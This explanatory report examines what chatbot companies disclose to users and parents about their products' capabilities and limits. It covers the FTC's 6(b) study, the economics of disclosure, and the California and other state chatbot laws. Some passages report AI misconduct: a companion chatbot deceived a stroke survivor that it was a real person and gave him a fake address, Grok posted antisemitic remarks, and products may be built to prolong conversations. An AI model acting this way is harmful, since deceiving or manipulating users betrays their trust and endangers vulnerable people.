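# What AI companies tell users and parents about what their products can and cannot do

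## What users need to know, and how it differs from knowledge of the model

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude help with almost any task, from homework to tax forms. Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The companies that offer chatbots publish a lot about them in advertisements, app stores, help pages, contracts and technical reports. User-facing disclosure is the information about an AI product that a company gives to users or their parents in a place and form meant for them. It covers what the product does well, where it fails, who it is suitable for, which subjects it restricts, who reads the conversations, and what happens after a harmful answer.

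Most discussion of AI transparency is about models' training data, architecture and evaluations. Developers write about these for specialists. Someone who had read all of that material would still not know how an app treats a 14-year-old's account, because the model is only one part of the app.

### The product and the model inside it

A language model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) and the design for combining them. A developer sets the numbers by training the model on huge amounts of text. The model by itself only turns text into more text, so somebody has to add at least a screen to type into before people can use it. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

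Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, looked for a sharper boundary between model and system. They searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions, then checked whether each part of a chatbot is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. The weights meet both conditions. The system prompt (standing instructions that the company places ahead of a conversation), the setting that controls how random the answers are, and a database from which the product fetches documents do not. A filter that blocks certain questions or answers may count as part of a model if it has trained parameters of its own, but a list of banned words does not.

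Their "system" is a technical concept. The product a customer uses is broader still and includes a minimum age, a retention period for deleted chats, a complaints desk, and perhaps staff who read conversations after an automatic alert.

A parent may want to know whether an app treats teenagers differently from adults, whether it will discuss self-harm, whether employees may read the chats, and whether anyone will alert the family in an emergency. Even if the developer published the model's weights, all its training data and every test result, the parent could at best get a partial answer to the question about self-harm, and only for the model without the app's instructions and filters.

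An incident in July 2025 suggests how much the parts added to a model can change a product's behavior. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a faulty system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company said an outdated instruction, included by mistake, led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. In a statement that appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it traced the fault to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. This is xAI's own account, and a company that builds a model has some reason to blame something else. But if the account is right, an accurate description of the model would have stayed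 accurate after the update and would not have warned users about the change in Grok's behavior.

A Chinese court took a similar view of the chatbot app AlienChat, in a case Sun and colleagues discuss. It convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material, and held them responsible rather than the underlying model because parts of the app had led the model to produce the material.

Many products can also use the same model. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes a system prompt for its own website and apps. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software, according to Anthropic's *System prompts* page. When a pupil uses Claude in another company's homework app, Claude therefore runs on whatever instructions that company wrote. Anthropic publishes its own prompt, which tells users more than they could learn from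 the model's weights, but for current models it publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when web search is on. The company also offers a single underlying model under two names with different safeguards, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Users still need some facts about the model, explained in terms of what they mean for someone using the product. A tendency to invent facts, for example, comes from the model and can appear in any product built on it. Sun and colleagues also point to Italy, where the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. The service returned after OpenAI added further disclosures. Those disclosures changed what people knew about the service, but they did not remove any personal data that may already have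 become embedded in the model.

### Claims, warnings and notices

A *capability* is something the product can do, such as turning rough notes into a clear letter, whether or not anyone mentions it. A *limit* is something the product does badly, cannot do, or will not do because its maker has blocked it. For example, a chatbot may sometimes cite studies that do not exist. Capabilities and limits are both facts about the product, and they can change with the version, the settings and the type of account.

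A *capability claim* is a statement that a product can do a certain thing or do it to a certain standard. Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. Anthropic's announcement that its newest models "formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours" specifies a task and a time. DoNotPay's slogan, "The world's first robot lawyer", leaves customers to guess which legal work the product covers. MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, mentions the slogan among recent US enforcement cases.

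A *disclaimer* is a short general warning that a product may be wrong or is no substitute for a professional. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* says that ChatGPT "can be helpful—but it's not always right". This warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to check. A few lines later, the page more usefully lists particular limits: wrong dates and definitions, made-up quotations and references, and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. A student writing a bibliography can tell from this list that the references need checking.

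An *identity notice* tells users that they are dealing with an AI: "You are chatting with an AI, not a person." This can matter a great deal to someone like Mr. Wongbandue, whose case is described in *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, by US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026). He was less able to focus after a stroke, and an AI companion repeatedly assured him that he was talking to a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet. An identity notice contradicts only the claim that the AI is a person, so someone who knows that ChatGPT is a machine can still trust a citation it invented.

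*Model documentation* is technical information about the model, written by developers mainly for specialists. A typical sentence might read, "We measured how often the model gave a harmful answer to a fixed set of 500 test questions." The best-known form is the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. The name is a little misleading, because much of a system card is about the model rather than any one app.

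### What the FTC asked seven companies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and polices competition, has listed in detail what a chatbot company might tell its users. In September 2025 it voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. Among other things, it asked how the companies inform users and parents about features, capabilities, the intended audience, possible negative impacts, and data collection and handling.

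The FTC gave its reasons in its *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*. Media reports suggested that some companies had released companions without adequately checking the effects on children's safety and privacy. The commissioners worried about instructions for violent or illegal acts, and about sexual role-play with minors. They also thought a child might confide more in a program that communicates like a friend, and that companies might then sell or exploit what the child typed.

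The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* required each company to return a sworn report within 45 days, covering the period since January 1, 2022 unless a question specified a different one. It defines an AI companion broadly, as any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for instance by offering emotional support, educational or professional advice, or entertainment. This definition covers general chatbots as well as role-playing characters. California's chatbot laws define a companion chatbot more narrowly, by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship.

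Specification 9 of the order deals with what companies tell people. It covers statements about:

- uses, features, capability, accuracy and reliability, with a separate item for characters that pose as licensed professionals;
- limitations, risks, negative impacts and common complaints;
- answers or recommendations that a third party has paid for;
- the handling of personal information, including the conversations themselves;
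- the intended audience, use by minors, and any parental controls or time limits.

The FTC's order also requires the companies to describe what they do. They must explain how they decide whether to allow sexual conversations and how those decisions affected what minors saw. They must describe how they detect harm after release, whether by software, human review or complaints, and give monthly counts of complaints about the chatbot's outputs. They must list who can see users' data and how long the companies keep it after a user deletes it. They must also name the model behind each product, with dates, and separately describe the system prompts, filters and memories that shape the product's answers. Anyone with a company's answers about both its statements and its conduct could compare the two, which an outsider can do only in part.

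The order covers several things that users need to know, but mainly as matters of company conduct. Specification 9 does not single out topic restrictions, the rules or filters that make a product refuse, limit or change its answers on a subject. The order's detailed questions about a restricted subject concern sex, not subjects such as politics or medicine. The order includes human review, in which staff or contractors read conversations, as a way of finding problems. It has no separate question on whether users know about this review or about the steps that follow a harmful answer.

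### What belongs on a user's list, and on a parent's

An adult who is deciding whether to rely on a chatbot has reason to ask:

- Which tasks does it do reliably, and where does it go wrong in ways that are hard to notice?
- For whom, and for what use, did the company build it?
- Which subjects does it refuse or answer differently, and can the user see when this happens?
- Does the company, or an advertiser, pursue some aim of its own in the answers?
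- Who may read the conversations, on what occasions, and how long does the company keep them?
- Where can the user report a harmful answer, and what steps follow if the user speaks of suicide?

The question about intended use matters in practice. Almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 reported turning to a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Congress's audit office. A company that built a general assistant may not have tested it for that purpose, and a young person using it cannot tell from the screen whether the company did.

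Parents need the same answers about their child's conversations. They also need to know the minimum age and how the company checks it, what changes once the company knows or suspects that a user is a minor, and whether the company will ever alert them. The FTC also asks companies about whether parents can request deletion of a child's data, about default settings, and about how many users in each age group opted in to protective ones. Default settings matter because a control that is off by default protects only the children whose parents know about it.

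This part of the subject is not very controversial. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans ineffective measures borrowed from social media policy. It instead favours transparency, targeted safeguards and more power for parents.

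Older adults get less attention. The FTC named the elderly alongside children as a vulnerable group when it opened the study, but the standard age groups in its order put everyone aged 25 or over in one band. Figures grouped this way could not distinguish a 26-year-old student from a man like Mr. Wongbandue. In February 2026, Scott and Gillibrand urged the agency to examine how companions affect older people at risk.

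The FTC has not yet published a report on the study. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex in June 2026 that data was arriving, that the companies were cooperating, and that he expected to publish sometime in 2027. He estimated that such studies usually take about five years. He said the companies' answers will help the agency learn what consumers expect, and so judge whether companies' statements about their products are false. Readers may not learn which company does what, because the FTC has promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

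In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate investigation of possible consumer-protection violations, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the chatbot study.

### Where the information appears

The FTC asked about the "placement, prominence, and timing" of statements as well as their content. Where a company puts a fact can determine whether it reaches nearly every user or almost none. The order mentions advertisements, information for app stores and rating bodies, the chatbot's own outputs, terms and policies, FAQs, and help articles. The table adds in-chat notices, pages for parents, and system cards. Its last column is a judgement based on the form and position of each place, not a measurement.

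| Place | What it mostly contains | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement or launch announcement | Capability claims | People who have not yet used the product |
| App-store listing | Features, age rating, summary of data use | Whoever installs the app, sometimes a parent |
| In-chat notice | Identity notice or one-line disclaimer | Nearly all users, though perhaps only the first few times |
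| The chatbot's own answers | Whatever it generates about its abilities and rules | Users who think to ask |
| Help page | Particular limits, settings, ways to report an answer | Users who already have a doubt or a problem |
| Page or control panel for parents | Age settings, alerts, time limits | Parents who know that it exists |
| Terms of service and privacy policy | Permitted uses, minimum age, data rights, liability | Lawyers, regulators, journalists and a few users |
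| System card | Tests, risks and safeguards | Researchers, officials, some business customers |

No employee drafts the chatbot's own answers, which sets them apart from the other entries here. They can be false, as when a chatbot assured Mr. Wongbandue that he was talking to a person. They also depend on the system prompt, which Anthropic uses to give Claude current information about the company's models and products. The quality of Claude's answers about itself is therefore partly determined by what the company includes there. The FTC treats such answers as statements by the company, and ordered each firm to hand over a representative sample.

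Two OpenAI pages show that where a company puts information can affect what users learn. *Responsible and safe use of AI*, OpenAI's guide for anyone who uses ChatGPT, warns in its opening that the models may sometimes produce incorrect information. The warning about invented quotations, studies and references is on the help page. A user who reads only the guide's opening learns that the models make mistakes, but has to look further to find out what kind to expect.

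## Theory: why sellers leave things out and when a warning helps

Around 1980, economists explained why a seller might disclose even unfavourable facts about a product when no law requires it. They call the argument unravelling. If it held for AI products, users would need little protection beyond a ban on lying. But several of its premises fail for chatbots, and each failure lets a company withhold something users would want to know.

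### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, but buyers cannot look. The seller may not lie, but may keep quiet or be vague. If the label gives no number, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they can conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". Buyers assume the lowest number that fits the label, so the seller does best to print the true number.

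The name "unravelling" comes from the way silence loses its value step by step. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and buyers pay what they expect to get.

1. If all sellers stay silent, buyers expect a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 are losing money, so they prove their quality.
2. Buyers now know that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, and they pay 2. The seller with a 3 speaks up.
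3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, and buyers pay 1.5. The seller with a 2 speaks up.
4. Only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure, and buyers pay 1 for a silent product.

Grossman's proof is more general. In it, a seller can always prove the product's exact quality and charge what that quality is worth. If the sellers of a better and a worse product made the same statement, buyers couldn't tell them apart and would pay a price between the two products' values. The seller of the better product could get more by proving its quality, and so would not make that statement. Buyers can therefore work out the quality behind any statement they hear. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the same buyer again, the seller most tempted to mislead. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman whose customers expect anything he withholds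 to be unfavorable.

### Where the premises fail for AI products

The argument holds only when claims are easy to verify. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but as Grossman pointed out, nobody can easily verify a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", partly because "best" could mean so many things. DoNotPay's "world's first robot lawyer" has the same problem. Using the product doesn't settle whether such a claim is true either. A tenant who asks a chatbot about eviction law usually doesn't know the answer, so they may not recognize a wrong one. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence that people struggle to judge an algorithm's predictions both before and after they use it, and that explanations can make this worse.

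Grossman also assumed that all buyers are alike, so he could rank products from worst to best. Chatbots can't be ranked this way because their users need different things. One that rewrites letters well but invents references is good for an office manager and poor for a doctoral student. The student might ask about references, and Grossman thought buyers would ask whenever a few specific facts mattered to them. He thought the case for a disclosure law was stronger where "a consumer literally has no idea of what to ask". He was thinking of houses, which can have countless defects, but a first-time chatbot user is in much the same position.

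Unlike the apples in the box, an AI product can change after a company has described it. xAI, for example, traced Grok's antisemitic posts to a code change made the same week. To prove its product's quality, a company would have to test it again after each significant change, and users would have to read the new results. Grossman warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and asked readers to view his policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

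A company may also not know how good its product is at a given task. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* models a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has bad results or none, so a seller with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one with nothing to report. If a chatbot company publishes nothing on how its product handles teenagers' questions about depression, parents can't tell whether the results were poor or nobody ran the test.

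Grossman proposed warranties for claims that nobody can verify. A carmaker cannot easily prove how well it builds cars, but everyone can see a breakdown, so it can promise to pay for breakdowns. Buyers would rightly suspect a seller who promised less than full cover. An AI company could in principle pay users for every invented reference, but Grossman's basic model assumes that customers cannot affect how often the product fails, and chatbot users can affect this through the questions they write. He was surprised that sellers use warranties so little even for ordinary products, and gave the example that people can buy health insurance, but not usually from their doctor.

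### How people read silence

Even when quality is easy to prove and falls on a single scale, unravelling needs buyers who notice silence and infer that the seller is hiding something bad. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory. A sender held private information and chose either to reveal it truthfully or to stay silent, and a receiver then had to respond. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were too trusting of silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on earlier rounds. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so senders seem to have understood that silence would benefit them.

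*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) builds on that game and gives a sense of how large the mistake is. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. Senders showed 57.2% of all numbers but only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s. If the five numbers came up equally often, nearly four in five of the hidden ones were 1s or 2s. Yet receivers who saw nothing guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as if numbers were hidden at random.

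Farina and Leccese then gave senders two numbers, which is closer to selling a product with several qualities. Senders expected receivers to grow suspicious on seeing one number and a blank, so they doubled their disclosure of 1s and 2s, to 33.4%. But receivers' guesses about hidden numbers barely changed. On this evidence, a company that publishes its chatbot's coding scores but nothing about medical questions could expect many readers to assume that the medical answers are about average.

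These are games with abstract numbers, and people may be warier of a company than of a stranger in a laboratory. But players learn from feedback that is scarce outside the laboratory. Someone who relies on an invented reference may never find out, let alone connect the error to something the company left off its website. A column on VoxEU about the experiments of Jin and colleagues concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". One way would be a standard form with visible blanks, so that a parent would see "Tested with users under 16: no information" instead of a page that doesn't mention the subject.

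### Choosing which truths to tell

AI companies publish many test results, which raises the problem of selective disclosure. In Milgrom's model, a seller who has many pieces of true evidence but room to show only some of them shows the most favorable ones.

Suppose a weak model has a 10% chance of a top score on any one test and a strong model has a 40% chance. If each takes a single test, a top score is four times as likely to come from the strong model. If each company instead runs 50 independent tests and advertises its best result, the weak model will get at least one top score 99.5% of the time, and the strong model practically always. A buyer then learns almost nothing from the advertisements, even though they are all true.

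*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment. Senders could show at most one or three pieces of evidence, from a pool that ranged from just that many up to 50. When the pool was large, they rarely concealed evidence by leaving a space empty, and instead filled the space with their most favorable items. Receivers became more skeptical as the pool grew, but still guessed too high. Their mistakes about selected evidence were about as large as those about concealed evidence, and did more harm overall because selection was much more common. A minority of senders behaved better than the theory predicts and held back favorable evidence when the truth was unfavorable.

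Receivers in that experiment knew the size of the pool, but someone reading a launch announcement doesn't know how many tests the company ran. Farina and colleagues also found that requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of items is of little use, because senders with plenty of evidence already do so. A useful rule would have to specify which results a company must publish, as well as how many.

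Sellers can also be truthful but unhelpful by using vague language. In an experiment reported in *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), senders used vague messages to fool less sophisticated receivers. When senders had to be precise, their messages were easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed anything, and naive receivers misread the silence instead. A regulator that bans vague claims about "advanced reasoning" without requiring specific ones could face the same problem.

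### What has to happen before a warning works

When a company does disclose a fact, the disclosure helps only if it changes what somebody does. Psychologists who study safety labels break this into steps: the user has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it and act on it. Some users drop out at each step. If half of users notice a warning, 80% of those understand it, 70% of those believe it, and half of those act on it, the warning changes the behavior of 14% of users. Clearer wording would not help the half who never noticed the warning.

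Users may misunderstand a warning about "mistakes", taking it to mean outdated facts and not a court case that never happened. They may also not believe it, since someone who has had two hundred good answers has some reason to discount a warning that came with every one. And to act on a warning, users need a check that they can carry out. A student can look up a reference in a minute, but a claim about how two drugs interact is hard to check for a patient, who may have asked the chatbot because no doctor was available.

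Belief also depends on what people think a speaker wants from them. In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about how and why others try to influence them. Someone who recognizes a sales pitch can discount it. On this account, disclosure matters most when people had not realized someone was trying to persuade them. For example, the label "advertisement" can change how people read an article that looks like news, but it adds little to a car commercial, which viewers already recognize as an ad.

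By this reasoning, an identity notice should do little for users who already know they are talking to a machine. A notice that a hotel chain paid for a recommendation should have more effect on them, because the answer may look just like an unpaid one. The same applies to output steering, which means designing a product so that its answers pursue an aim the user didn't set and may not know about. For example, a user who knows that a companion chatbot is an AI could still miss that it was built to prolong conversations. But users who know about a motive still have to judge how far to discount the advice. A traveler who learns of the payment might reject a hotel that would have suited them.

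Most chatbot errors have no motive behind them. Nobody gains from an invented reference, so users need to know how often the product makes mistakes, and on what kinds of questions, to guard against one.

### A worked example

Suppose that 80% of a user's questions are ordinary, and the chatbot gets 5% of them wrong. The other 20% are risky, perhaps because they ask for references, and it gets 30% of those wrong. The user loses 8 units from an error they don't catch and 1 unit from each check, and a check always catches the error. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate times 8 is more than 1, or when the error rate is above 12.5%.

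The average error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. A user who knows only this average expects to lose 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 on each question. That is less than the cost of a check, so this user checks nothing.

A user who knows both rates and can tell the two kinds of question apart expects to lose 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 on an ordinary question and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 on a risky one. They check only the risky ones. Their average loss, including checking, is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, about a third less than before.

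| What the user does | Checks per 100 questions | Uncaught errors per 100 questions | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Checks everything | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Checks only risky questions | 20 | 4 | 0.52 |

The accurate average doesn't help this user, who would have done the same without it. A disclaimer that scared them into checking every answer would leave them worse off than no disclaimer. When the stakes are higher, knowing both rates helps in a different way, by saving unnecessary checks. If an uncaught error means a loss of 12, the user who knows only the average checks everything and loses 1 per question. The user who knows both rates still checks only the risky fifth and loses an average of 0.68 per question.

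The result depends on generous assumptions about how well users recognize risky questions and how often checks catch errors. If the user recognizes only half of the risky questions, the loss with the original numbers rises from 0.52 to 0.66. If checks catch fewer than about 42% of errors, even the risky questions are not worth checking. The patient with the drug question may be in this position, and would then be better off with a product that declined to answer or sent them to a pharmacist.

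### The dispute over mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think laws that require sellers to disclose what they would otherwise leave out are usually a mistake. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, attributed the failure of these laws to the politics that produce them, the incentives of the companies that have to comply and, above all, the difficulty of using the information. They also argued that the laws often hurt the people they are supposed to help. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

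The worked example partly supports their case. Suppose the effort of finding and understanding the two error rates is equivalent to a loss of 10, in the same units. The information saves the user 0.28 per question, so the savings exceed the effort after 36 questions. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will reach that number easily, but someone who tries an app twice will lose more than they gain. The user also has to repeat the effort after a major update and for every other app on the phone. Grossman had a related worry that, under broad disclosure laws, sellers who fear a lawsuit over an omitted fact will disclose so much, a lot of it irrelevant, that buyers can no longer find the facts that matter.

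In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) told policymakers to decide which problems need a serious response and what kind would help. For chatbots, that might mean regulating how a product treats a 14-year-old instead of requiring another disclosure for parents.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* responds that their book overreaches and ignores many cases in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already written in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that in such cases the information tends to be simple and comparable and to reach people when and where they make a choice, and companies tend to notice that customers are choosing differently.

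Restaurant hygiene grades meet those conditions very well. In Los Angeles County, which introduced them in 1998, an inspector scores the kitchen and the restaurant posts a letter grade by the entrance, where diners can compare it with the grades of nearby restaurants. Research that Erlei and colleagues review found that prominent hygiene cards improved restaurants' practices and shifted customers toward better-graded restaurants. Farina and Leccese cite field evidence that restaurants withheld their cards. This counts against the unravelling argument, since a card is official proof and costs almost nothing to display. The withholding is also a reason to make posting compulsory.

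The evidence that hygiene grades made people healthier is weaker than the evidence that diners and kitchens responded to them. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie credited the Los Angeles grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, but in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reported that the finding did not hold up with better data and methods. The grades are still strong evidence that disclosure can change behavior.

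A chatbot is harder to grade than a restaurant kitchen. A single letter grade would have the same weakness as the 10% average in the worked example, although even a crude accuracy label helped people avoid poor AI systems in Erlei and colleagues' experiment. AI companies might also tune their models to the graded test. According to the same review, public report cards in health care led some providers to select patients by risk.

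Another difference is that a diner decides once, at the door, while a chatbot user decides with every answer whether to rely on it. Under Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions, a warning beside the reference itself should therefore work better than a grade in the app store. Parents are more like diners, since they often decide once, when a child wants to install an app. Much of what they need to know then, such as the minimum age or whether the app can send them an alert, also fits on a short label that a regulator could check.

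## What the law requires companies to tell users and parents

The chatbot laws of US states and the European Union mostly require companies to tell users that a chatbot is an AI. Several states also require companies to describe how they protect children and people in crisis. A government could also require companies to give parents a short label that a regulator can check, or to tell users which kinds of answers are most often wrong, but these laws mostly do not. Very few of their requirements cover what a chatbot does well or how often it makes mistakes. The most detailed requirement of that kind is an EU duty to inform businesses, which does not apply yet.

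### SB 243 in California

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to operators, the companies that make these chatbots available to users in the state. Under the act itself, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an operator must:

- notify users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled;
- publish details of its crisis protocol, the steps the product follows when a user speaks of suicide or self-harm;
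- tell users, in the app or browser, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors;
- tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them of this at least every three hours, along with a reminder to take a break.

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so a product may count as one even if its maker sells it for something else. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect the definition to cover some general chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which products the law covers. So a parent can't easily tell whether the law applies to the general chatbot a child uses for homework.

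Only the suitability warning concerns a limit of the product. All users must see it, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but the law does not specify its form or timing. The warning is also too general to be of much use, because it doesn't tell parents which minors the chatbot may not suit, at what age, or because of which subjects. An operator could show the same warning whether it had tested the chatbot carefully with teenagers or had never tested it.

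From July 2027, operators must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, and the office must post data from the reports. This number will be hard to interpret, because it can rise when more people use the product, when more of them are in distress, or when the software gets better at detecting distress. An earlier version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also required operators to count how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, which would have been more informative about the product. That version called for regular independent audits too, with a public summary. Legislators replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games. The bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a later California Legislature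 analysis.

### What Adam's Law adds

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for young people. In his veto message, which a California Legislature analysis reproduces, he promised to work on a new bill building on SB 243. On September 10, 2026, he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) leaves most of SB 243 in place. It keeps the general identity notice and the published crisis protocol, and does not change the suitability warning or the yearly report. It replaces the special rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, with longer ones. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Eichen and Leong note, but its new rules on notices don't start until July 1. Read literally, the two acts entitle a child to an identity notice during those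 six months only if a reasonable person would be misled.

From July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its product must tell them, in language and a format that suit a child, that they are talking to an AI, and must repeat this during long sessions. If the child's account is linked to a parent's, the operator must warn the child that the parent may get an alert. Other disclosures to children must be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child".

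If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify the linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, so the parent may not get an alert. If the operator later learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. By default, the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and it must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The memory rule is slightly looser for users aged 16 and over. Operators must promote the parental controls, for example with reminders and tutorials. Because the defaults protect children even if their parents never hear of the controls, parents need the information mainly to decide whether to relax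 a setting.

Adam's Law requires operators to test their interfaces with representative samples of children and parents by January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, to make sure people can find and use the safety features. Most disclosure laws don't require companies to check whether anyone notices or understands what they disclose. But Adam's Law sets no pass mark, and operators need only document their design decisions, without publishing the test results.

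Operators must also give third parties, such as teachers or researchers, a way to report incidents that put children at risk. The attorney general must open a separate complaints channel by 2028.

### What the public gets to see

The main public document under Adam's Law is the child safety policy, which an operator must post on its website and keep accurate. It must give a "high-level description" of how the chatbot is designed to prevent harm to children and how it responds when it detects harm. It must also cover age checks, data and advertising rules, default settings, and the crisis protocol. The results of the operator's tests are in other documents.

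| Document | What it contains | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Summary of test results for each type of harm, and the methods used | Nobody routinely; auditors can see it |
| Child safety policy | High-level description of safeguards | The public |
| Full audit report | Detailed findings on safeguards and how well the operator tested them | The operator; the attorney general may request it for cause |
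| Summary of the audit | Findings on the main subjects of the audit | The attorney general |
| High-level summary of the audit | Results of the auditor's assessment | The public |
| Interface records | Design decisions about safety features | Nobody routinely |

A policy could therefore explain that a chatbot steers children away from talk of self-harm and leave out how often it failed to do so in tests. Only the risk assessment has to summarize those results, and operators can choose whether to publish it. If they don't, parents may not be suspicious enough of the omission, like many people in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

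The audits could correct a misleading policy, but they will come late. Chatbots already on the market must have their first audit by January 1, 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The operator must post the high-level summary within 90 days of receiving the auditor's report.

An operator that keeps children out has to publish much less, only a high-level description of how it checks ages. Anthropic, for example, does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. If Claude counts as a companion chatbot, Anthropic would have to give the public this description and the notices that remain from SB 243, but not a child safety policy.

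Families also have less power to enforce the publication rules than the rules on safeguards. Under Adam's Law, they can sue for actual harm if an operator breaks the rules on crisis response, notices to children, default settings or the chatbot's behavior, but not over a missing or inaccurate safety policy or the operator's failure to test its interface. Only public prosecutors can act on those breaches, and they can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

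### Other states

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, September 1, 2026) compares twelve states' companion-chatbot laws. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve require identity notices and crisis protocols, but only some require operators to post the protocols online. Some states require the identity notice at the start of a conversation, and others require it to be repeated. Washington goes furthest by requiring operators to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human, which several other states forbid only with minors. Ten have extra rules for minors, usually on sexual content, emotional manipulation and parental controls.

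Several of the laws also forbid operators from letting a chatbot pass as a mental health professional. Colorado's version also covers other health care providers, dietitians and attorneys. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight more state laws that regulate only mental health chatbots and contain similar restrictions. These restrictions don't require companies to tell users how good a chatbot's advice on depression or eviction is.

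Colorado has gone further than most states on the form of notices. In August 2026, its attorney general proposed the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), which would require notices to be accurate, free of jargon, readable on a small screen and available in the languages the operator normally uses. Notices would also have to suit the "vulnerabilities or unique characteristics" of the person who receives them. Minors would see the identity notice throughout an on-screen conversation, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. But the draft mostly improves how companies deliver notices and adds little to what users learn about the quality of the answers.

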